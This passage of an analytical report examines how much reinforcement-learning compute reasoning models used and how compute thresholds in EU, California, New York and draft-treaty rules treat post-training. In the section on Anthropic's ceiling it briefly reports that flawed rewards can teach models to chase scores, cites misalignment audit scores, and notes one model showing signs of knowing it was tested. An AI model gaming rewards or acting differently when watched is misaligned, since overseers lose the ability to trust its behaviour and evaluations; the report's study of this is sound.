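To place a commercial model on any of these curves, a forecaster needs to know how much reinforcement learning it had. In spring 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI collected the public information and found very little outside DeepSeek's paper. Developers have since released more, but they report it in FLOP, GPU-hours, money, or multiples of an earlier model's compute, which are hard to convert into one another. The table keeps these units separate. The rows for R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 cover all post-training, and the percentages for R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are this report's calculations.

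| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining FLOP | Share of pretraining GPU-hours or cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, with R1-Zero | January 2025 | 147,000 H800-hours | 0.3% to 1.0% | 5.5% of GPU-hours | Hours disclosed, FLOP calculated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 140,000 H100-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.4%, probably too high | 0.5% of GPU-hours | Hours disclosed, FLOP inferred |
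| Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | About 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Under 0.01% | – | Inferred from disclosed settings and a chart |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1 | – | – | Read from a chart |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal to pretraining, unit unclear | – | – | Read from a chart |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Perhaps 10 times o3 | – | – | Inferred from shorter answers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | – | – | More than 10% of cost | Disclosed |
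| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP, pretraining included | – | – | Disclosed as a ceiling |

### Models taught by other models

Llama-Nemotron Ultra is Nvidia's reworked version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 253 billion parameters. Nvidia disclosed that reinforcement learning for reasoning took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, which Epoch AI converted into FLOP:

140,000 hours × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 30% ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

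The assumed 30% utilisation is doubtful. Epoch AI took it from large pretraining runs and warned that reinforcement learning might be different. R1-Zero's chips reached only 2% to 5% of their 16-bit peak, and at that rate Nvidia's GPU-hours come to between 1.0 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assumed a year later gives 2.5 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP (own calculations). Nvidia's utilisation may well have been higher than R1-Zero's, because its model uses all its parameters for every token and so avoids the delay of sending tokens to separate experts. But 30% seems too high for a run that had to generate its own training text.

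Nvidia's GPU-hour total doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is surprisingly high, at nearly the 147,000 GPU-hours used for R1 and R1-Zero together. This is only 0.5% of pretraining because Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many GPU-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3.

Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning used far less reinforcement-learning compute than R1-Zero. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, with 8 answers to each of 64 problems per step, or 512 answers. R1-Zero generated the same number per step but ran for 10,400 steps, so Microsoft's total of about 46,000 answers was less than 1% of R1-Zero's (own calculation). Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's run generated 460 million tokens and used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, based on an average answer length of roughly 10,000 tokens read off a chart. If the true average were twice as long, the total would still be under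 10²⁰ FLOP. At R1-Zero's utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost roughly $400 to $1,100 (own hypothetical calculation).

Both models scored well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI considered Llama-Nemotron Ultra comparable to R1 and o1. Before the reinforcement learning, however, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft had fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by o3-mini.

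This kind of fine-tuning reduces the need for reinforcement learning because it takes the model past the phase in which every answer in a group fails, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. Reinforcement learning then mostly has to make good answers more frequent, which requires little information. The rewards in Microsoft's run could have supplied at most 46,000 bits, or less than 6 kilobytes (own calculation).

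DeepSeek saw the same effect in its own models. R1, whose training started from text that R1-Zero helped produce, took less than half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero.

A student model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Epoch AI therefore doubted that anyone could infer much from either model about o1 or o3, which had no stronger reasoning model to learn from. Phi-4-reasoning does show that a good benchmark score is poor evidence of how much reinforcement learning a model had.

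It is harder to tell whether Nvidia's model needed fewer rollouts than R1-Zero. At 30% utilisation, 140,000 hours would have been enough to generate about 100 billion tokens, at least twice as many as R1-Zero generated. At R1-Zero's utilisation, the total would have been 7 to 17 billion, fewer than R1-Zero generated (own calculation).

### Multiples of an unknown quantity

OpenAI's chart for o3 shows ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as for o1, but OpenAI never published o1's total. Epoch AI suggested using R1 as a baseline because it scored about as well as o1. Multiplying the January 2025 estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1 by ten gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for o3, nearly twice the compute of V3's pretraining. The corrected count for R1's reinforcement learning is below 3 × 10²² FLOP, which gives 0.9 × 10²³ to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP for o3 (own calculation).

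Neither figure deserves much confidence. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably the larger model because it cost much more to run. A larger model needs more compute for the same number of rollouts. DeepSeek had fewer chips and more reason to economise, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and may have had better methods. According to Denain and Wu, the final training runs for all the models in their 2024 estimate for OpenAI, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million together, which sets a very loose upper limit on o1's training cost.

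For Grok 4, xAI showed a chart on which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pretraining. If the chart measures FLOPs, that share would be at least 160 times R1-Zero's 0.2% to 0.6%. But if it measures chip time, and xAI's chips lost as much efficiency in reinforcement learning as DeepSeek's did, the FLOP share would be only 6% to 14% (own hypothetical calculation). That is still far more than R1-Zero's share, but it would put Grok 4 at a very different point on a curve like the one from the chess experiments than the FLOP reading would.

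The evidence for the GPT-5 figure is even weaker, because Ord inferred it only from the model's shorter answers. Developers can also shorten answers by penalizing length, without ten times the training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a successor to R1, lists a length penalty among the rewards for reasoning tasks, so a correct answer gets a higher reward if it is short.

### What ten percent means for DeepSeek-V3.2

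DeepSeek-V3.2 is the best-documented case after R1. In its report on the model, DeepSeek attributes part of the gap between open models and the leading commercial ones to too little post-training compute, and gives its own post-training budget as "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". It says this budget and better tool-use data helped V3.2 perform comparably to GPT-5.

The number sounds like a large step up from R1, whose reinforcement learning took less than 1% of pretraining FLOP. That comparison mixes units. V3.2's figure is a share of cost, and R1's share of cost was 5.5%. The absolute amounts are even less dramatic:

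10% × 2,664,000 GPU-hours = 266,400 GPU-hours

266,400 ÷ 147,000 ≈ 1.8

Ten percent of V3's pretraining compute is less than twice what DeepSeek had already used for R1 and R1-Zero together, but 6.5 times the 41,000 GPU-hours used for R1 alone. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $533,000 (own calculation). The word "exceeding" sets no upper limit, but if DeepSeek had used 20% or 30%, it would probably have said so in the paper's introduction.

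It is also unclear what the 10% is a percentage of. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training a checkpoint of the earlier V3.1 on another 946 billion tokens so that it could use a form of attention that needs less compute. At V3's training speed, that would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, and 10% of that is 17,000 (own calculation). This is less than half of what R1 took and would not be a scale-up, so DeepSeek almost certainly meant 10% of the full pretraining compute.

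The share may still be small when measured in FLOP. If the chips did as little arithmetic per hour as they had for R1-Zero, 10% of the GPU-hours would be 0.6% to 1.4% of the FLOP (own hypothetical calculation). DeepSeek may have become more efficient since R1, and an attention mechanism that needs less compute would have made long answers faster to generate, but the report's introduction gives no FLOP figure for comparison.

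DeepSeek split its reinforcement-learning compute between six specialist models and a single final model. It trained each specialist with large-scale reinforcement learning in one domain, such as mathematics, programming, or searching with tools. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. After training on that data, the final model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and thousands of steps of reinforcement learning then eliminated the difference. For tasks that involve tools, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts.

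The final model therefore relied on both its own reinforcement learning and that of the specialists. The same was true of R1 on a smaller scale, with R1-Zero as the specialist. Counting only the last run would miss more than two-thirds of R1's GPU-hours (own calculation), and the share it would miss for V3.2 cannot be determined.

### The recipes of 2026

Splitting the work among specialist models became common in 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, describes a standard three-stage recipe. The developer fine-tunes one model on reasoning, trains a set of specialists from it, and then merges their abilities into a single student model. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as examples.

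DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to Hugging Face's blog post *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives enough detail to calculate the pretraining compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's total. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters of V3's total (own calculations). The report's introduction gives no figure comparable to V3.2's 10%.

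Even with complete GPU-hour figures, it would be hard to decide what to count as reinforcement-learning compute. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with GRPO, using settings close to its earlier ones. It trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and limit. It then replaced the final reinforcement-learning stage used for V3.2 with on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but they are not scored as right or wrong. Instead, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the specialists.

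On-policy distillation uses rollouts but no reward, so it falls between the usual categories. The student has to generate text, which is slow, and the specialists have to process it, but the student learns something from every token. A strict count would include no reinforcement learning for the released V4 after fine-tuning, because the model inherited all of it from its teachers. A broader count would include every specialist and the distillation. The two counts could easily differ by more than the factor of 10 between successive generations of models on OpenAI's chart.

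Calculating the reward also takes more compute than it did for R1-Zero, when a simple program checked the answers. For tasks that no program can check, V4 grades its own answers by reasoning about each one against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading as well as its answers. Lambert notes that such graders are now common. The compute they use depends on how many answers they grade and how much they write about each one, and a count based on the model's own answers would leave it out.

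Much longer tasks probably matter more. Lambert shows data from Microsoft's AI division on a million rollouts from a single day of training. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts took more than eight days, or about 645,000 a day (own calculation), so the two differ more in the length of their rollouts than in the number per day. In Microsoft's data, the median mathematics or science problem takes 7 minutes and a competitive programming problem takes 34. A software engineering task takes 93 minutes and 249 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. Lambert estimates that the longest kinds of rollout probably run to millions of tokens each.

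Repeating R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts with V4-Pro, at a million tokens each, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, leaving out attention. That is about 16% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute (own hypothetical calculation), compared with under 1% for R1-Zero. The increase comes entirely from longer rollouts. If each rollout still ended in one right-or-wrong reward, the information per token would fall about a hundredfold or more.

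DeepSeek designed V4 for long contexts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek also built a system that can run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once for the model to act in. After an interruption, the system can resume a training step without repeating the tool calls the model has already made.

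Lambert's talk also cites a company-wide estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which shows post-training and reinforcement learning rising from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, and pretraining falling from 67% to 7%. These shares don't mean that a typical model from either company had eight times as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, because they include experiments, abandoned runs and unreleased models, which Denain and Wu found take most of a company's research compute. The figures for recent quarters are projections, and Lambert's talk takes them from a news site.

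Not all reinforcement-learning compute goes to training the model. After a July 2026 security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, according to Lambert. If a company monitors its models during reinforcement learning, the extra compute adds to its GPU-hours but doesn't improve the models' scores.

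### Anthropic's ceiling

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported on 6 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and credited the statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The report followed Kaplan's article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on Anthropic's website two days earlier. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Under the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

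Two Chinese reports, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), instead credit the compute figure to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who posted it on X the day Kaplan's article came out. McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. Some of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier of ability, and many used considerably less.

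The figure appears to cover the whole of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish confirmed on X that it includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If so, a model's reinforcement learning used at most 10²⁶ FLOP minus its pretraining compute. R1's reinforcement learning used about 3,600 to 11,000 times less compute than 10²⁶ FLOP (own calculation). A model within this limit could have used barely more reinforcement-learning compute than R1, or could have used most of its total compute on reinforcement learning.

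The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without making the statement false. Nesov thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for their initial pretraining alone, but because of the disclosure now thinks that some of them used less than 10²⁶ in total.

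Kaplan's article is more informative about reinforcement learning than the FLOP figure is. Pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers a serious drawback of using it to set limits. 机器之心 reproduces the numbers behind this argument. Lower loss is better, but losses are comparable only within one company because each company measured them on its own text. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

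| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic tested the public versions of OpenAI's models but the best internal configuration of its own. This difference makes comparisons between the two companies unreliable, but it should matter less for comparisons within each company.

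These numbers are also relevant to Epoch AI's estimates of compute-equivalent gain, which relied on guesses about which models shared a base model. The equal losses make it unlikely that better pretraining explains the difference in scores between GPT-4o and o1, or between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they do not prove that either pair shares a base model. The same is true of o3.

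Kaplan expects that a cap on pretraining would lead companies to use smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the cap would not apply. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in the reward of any one of them can teach a model to chase scores or behave badly in other ways.

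As evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through the same round of post-training. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing that it was being tested. The comparison doesn't fully support Kaplan's claim, because it varies the base model and not the amount of reinforcement learning, and so provides little evidence of how more reinforcement learning would affect a small model.

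Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most recent progress, so a run's total FLOP is now a worse guide to ability than its pretraining loss. A developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. The argument for using loss is in some tension with the first drawback. If reinforcement learning can add 22 points with almost no change in loss, then loss is also a poor guide to ability, and total FLOP at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning.

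### Two forecasts from early 2025

In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that reinforcement learning was so new that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He wrote that companies were working to raise this spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

The first part has held up well. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later declared for R1 falls within Amodei's range. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's 140,000 hours would cost $280,000 at the same $2 per hour (own calculation). Even the 10% minimum that DeepSeek gives for V3.2 comes to about half a million dollars. Epoch AI cautions that Amodei may not have had a particular model in mind, and any figures he had for other companies' spending were presumably guesses based on Anthropic's own.

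The second part is harder to check because the companies don't publish what they spend on a single model, but it has probably come true for whole companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. If OpenAI and Anthropic together now spend at least that much, and SemiAnalysis is right about the 55%, their post-training and reinforcement learning cost at least $2.7 billion a year (own calculation). The real figure is likely to be much higher.

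Epoch AI took "hundreds of millions" of dollars to mean more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most Claude models of 2026 used in total. But it converted the money at the efficiency of V3's pretraining. At R1-Zero's efficiency, $100 million buys only 3 × 10²⁴ to 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching 10²⁶ would take $1 billion to $3 billion (own hypothetical calculation). The real price is surely lower, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar and developers have had two years to improve their software. Still, a company could spend a few hundred million dollars on one model's reinforcement learning and remain under Anthropic's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP.

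OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in four months and used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3. Josh You forecast that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow no faster than training compute in general, about four times per year, and progress in reasoning models might slow down.

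The forecast started from the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, which was far too high. Its other example of reasoning training above 10²³ FLOP was Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose figure depends on the doubtful 30%. The starting point determines how far reinforcement-learning compute had to grow. The table repeats the calculation, assuming the largest runs start at 10²⁶ FLOP and grow fourfold per year (own calculation).

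| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Distance to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the early estimate for R1 | 170-fold | 8 to 15 months |
| 0.9 × 10²² to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, the corrected count | 3,600-fold to 11,000-fold | 13 to 27 months |

The early estimate, counted from spring 2025, puts the meeting point in the first half of 2026 or soon after, which matches You's expectation. The corrected count moves it to between mid-2026 and summer 2027. The original date would be more accurate if o1 and o3 used much more reinforcement learning than R1, as they may have.

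DeepSeek fell far short of this pace. About ten months passed between R1 and V3.2, enough for a hundredfold increase at the slower rate. That would have meant 14.7 million GPU-hours, more than five times V3's pretraining (own calculation), which is far too much to be described as "exceeding 10%". However, the forecast was about OpenAI and other leading companies, and DeepSeek had far fewer chips.

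The evidence for those companies is thin, but it suggests that reinforcement-learning compute matches pretraining compute at about the predicted time. xAI's chart shows the two matching for Grok 4 as early as July 2025, at least in whatever unit the chart uses. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training takes nearly eight times as much of the two companies' compute as pretraining in late 2026. If that estimate measures chip time, and if reinforcement learning is still as inefficient as it was for R1-Zero, post-training would use between half as many FLOP as pretraining and slightly more than pretraining (own hypothetical calculation).

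Compute for reasoning training may have caught up with pretraining compute without reaching "the overall frontier", which in the forecast meant the largest training runs anywhere. Growing fourfold per year, those runs would have gone from 10²⁶ FLOP in spring 2025 to almost 10²⁷ by December 2026. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. The forecast assumed that the best reasoning models would also come from some of the largest training runs.

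Developers have responded to the risk of running out of suitable problems by creating more. DeepSeek built 1,800 environments, and Anthropic built thousands. The expected slowdown has not appeared so far. Anthropic's index rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June 2026 to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 in the autumn, a rate of more than 20 points per year, compared with the 14 per year that Epoch AI measured for the best models since late 2024. This is limited evidence because it covers only two models on Anthropic's own version of the index.

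Reinforcement learning may not have caused that rise, either, because pretraining was improving quickly again. Anthropic's pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Its strongest unreleased model, from November, reached 0.225. METR also found rapid pretraining improvement at OpenAI, where loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the years before, though measured ability has not accelerated to match.

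## What a declared compute figure tells an outsider about a reasoning model

Forecasters can correct their estimates once a model comes out, but a government that cannot test a rival's model may have only the rival's declarations to go on. R1 is a useful test case because DeepSeek has published both the model and most of the figures an inspector would ask for. We can therefore consider what an outsider would have learned from each figure if DeepSeek had kept R1 secret and declared the figures one at a time.

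### What each figure would have revealed about R1

An inspector who knew only that pretraining used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have expected a model like DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59% on GPQA Diamond. One who also suspected reasoning training and applied Epoch AI's full range of compute-equivalent gains could only have put R1's score, which was 71.5%, between 59% and 83%.

An inspector could not have told from R1's total training FLOP that DeepSeek had done any reinforcement learning. All the post-training behind R1 raised the total by 0.3% to 1.0%, which is less than the error in the usual rule for estimating pretraining compute.

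A separate figure for RL compute would at least have shown that R1 was a reasoning model. Under Epoch AI's central estimate of a tenfold gain, that would have raised the best guess from 59% to 71%, but the range would have stayed almost as wide. An outsider learns little from the size of the RL figure without knowing the base model. DeepSeek trained Qwen 32B for about as many steps as R1-Zero, but Qwen 32B scored 31 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME.

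A low RL compute figure can also be misleading. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen 32B on R1's answers, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME with no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek could truthfully have declared zero RL compute for this model. A useful declaration therefore has to cover training on other models' outputs, and ideally how much reinforcement learning those models had.

With the number of rollouts and their average length, the inspector could recalculate the RL compute instead of trusting the declared figure. Epoch AI's first estimate for R1 was at least 30 times too high, mainly because Epoch AI had to guess the number of rollouts.

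Answer length shows how much of the model's ability depends on compute that users pay for. According to Tillman, an inspector could also have used the limit on answer length in R1's training to estimate roughly how far extra reasoning could improve the model. For newer models that keep improving when given more compute per task than in training, Tillman suggests measuring how far past the training level extra compute still helps, and how much it helps there compared with below that level. Both measurements need a baseline, which Tillman sets at the compute per task below which 99% of the training compute falls, so that a few enormous tasks don't distort it. Outsiders do not normally know how training compute was distributed across tasks.

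### What an inspector could check

The base model and the answer length are the easiest items to check, and only if the developer cooperates or has already published something.

| Item declared | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Pretraining FLOP | The parameters, if the weights are public, but not the number of tokens |
| RL compute | An upper limit, from the number of chips and days |
| Number and length of rollouts | Nothing without the training logs |
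| Base model | Its ability, if its weights are public, but not whether the secret model started from it |
| Use of other models' outputs | Very little |
| Answer length | The usual length, if the developer sells access |

Hardware records put an upper limit on a training run's compute but don't show how much it used. The 512 chips that trained R1-Zero for 198 hours could have done at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. An inspector who confirmed the number of chips and the hours could rule out anything above that, but could not tell whether the run had used 10²² FLOP or 10²³.

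Training on other models' outputs is the hardest item to verify. Even the developer may not know its full extent, because such outputs also enter the training data through web pages, as they did with V3-Base.

### R1 against four sets of rules

Three laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would ban large training runs altogether. The table compares R1 with each limit (own calculation).

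| Rule | Limit, FLOP | R1's figure, FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| EU, another company's changes to V3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 to 3.2 × 10²² | Below |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Draft treaty, new training run | 10²⁴ | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ (V3-Base) | Above |
| Draft treaty, post-training | 10²³ | 1.1 to 3.2 × 10²² | Below |
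| Draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 0.6 to 2.0 × 10²² (R1-Zero) | Unclear |

### How the EU counts post-training

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which compute to count. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they are not binding.

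Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100. By that logic, reinforcement-learning rollouts count, and so do the wrong answers DeepSeek threw away when it built R1's fine-tuning data. Providers may leave out failed experiments, reward-model training, and the training of any parent model used in distillation.

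The last exclusion matters for R1 because R1-Zero contributed only text to it. DeepSeek could plausibly treat R1-Zero as a parent model and leave out its 101,000 GPU-hours, more than two-thirds of the total. It could argue the same for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, whose parameter changes also did not carry over to the final model.

None of this affects R1's legal position, because DeepSeek would have needed roughly 200 to 600 times as much post-training to reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold (own calculation). The Commission also accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. For V3's total compute, a 30% error is 10²⁴ FLOP, or 31 to 90 times the compute used for all the post-training behind R1 (own calculation).

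The exclusion could matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its pretraining took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, 3% short of the threshold, and DeepSeek might be able to leave the training of the specialist models behind V4-Pro out of the total. The usual rule also omits attention, which could close the gap by itself. Whether V4-Pro is legally presumed to pose systemic risk may therefore depend on details that outsiders can't see.

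An outsider can also get a wrong figure from the Commission's two formulas. One multiplies 6 by total parameters and tokens, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Applied to V3, it gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well over the threshold. The other formula multiplies chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples, which would put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 9 to 29 times the real count (own calculations).

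### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. In principle, such a company takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

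R1 is a strong counterexample to the one-third test. Training V3-Base into R1 greatly changed the model's abilities, but a third of V3's compute is 34 to 100 times what that training used (own calculation). The test would not apply to DeepSeek itself, because later training by the original provider always belongs to the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary. But V3-Base is public, and another company could have given it the same training without becoming a provider under the test.

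If the original developer keeps its compute secret and the modifying company neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, that threshold is 10²³ FLOP, so the limit is 3.3 × 10²². Secrecy about V3's compute would have lowered the limit about 33-fold (own calculation), to just above the high estimate of 3.2 × 10²² for R1's post-training.

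The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. An internal note, summarised in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), did list a review of the threshold as a priority for the year. It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, the part of the law that could apply to a model like R1.

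### California and New York

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York copied this definition almost word for word in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That act amends the RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

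The law firm Cooley points out in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that post-training could now push a model over the law's compute threshold even if its pretraining did not. A model built on V3-Base would need roughly 3,000 to 9,000 times as much post-training compute as R1 used to cross that threshold (own calculation).

New York's original version came closer to addressing the problem because it also covered models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if they were made by knowledge distillation from a frontier model and their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law dropped this provision, the only one in either state's law aimed at what a model learns from another model's outputs. Even the original would have covered R1 only if R1 had been distilled from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no evidence shows that it was.

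The threshold may also miss some of the most capable models. If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

The two laws also give outsiders very little information about compute. A developer must publish a frontier model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, but these disclosures don't have to include a FLOP figure. At most, a reader can infer that the developer puts the model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

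California's legislature anticipated part of the problem, writing into the law that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to objections by narrowing the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold. They also replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered with a yearly report of recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. In writing the report, the department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model meets the definition. That is hard to verify when the definition is based on total FLOP, and would be harder if it were based on RL compute.

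### A treaty with its own limit on post-training

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Any further training of a model that already exists when the treaty takes effect would count as post-training and be limited to 10²³ FLOP. They added this limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. A treaty could not stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications.

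That limit is three to nine times the compute used for R1's post-training (own calculation). By Epoch AI's January 2025 estimate, the post-training would have exceeded the limit sixfold. Scher and colleagues probably relied on that estimate, because they cite Epoch AI's data and list V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. With the corrected count, the draft would permit the kind of modification that turned V3-Base into R1, provided inspectors approved any part of it above the monitoring threshold.

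Even monitoring is uncertain, because estimates of the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning fall on both sides of the 10²² threshold. If each later stage of R1's training counts as its own run, each was probably below the threshold, so DeepSeek could have carried them out without reporting them.

Before a training run above the compute threshold starts, the draft treaty requires the country responsible to report all training code, all training data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. Inspectors could search the training data for other models' outputs, which outsiders cannot reliably detect.

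### Why a run like R1-Zero's is hard to notice

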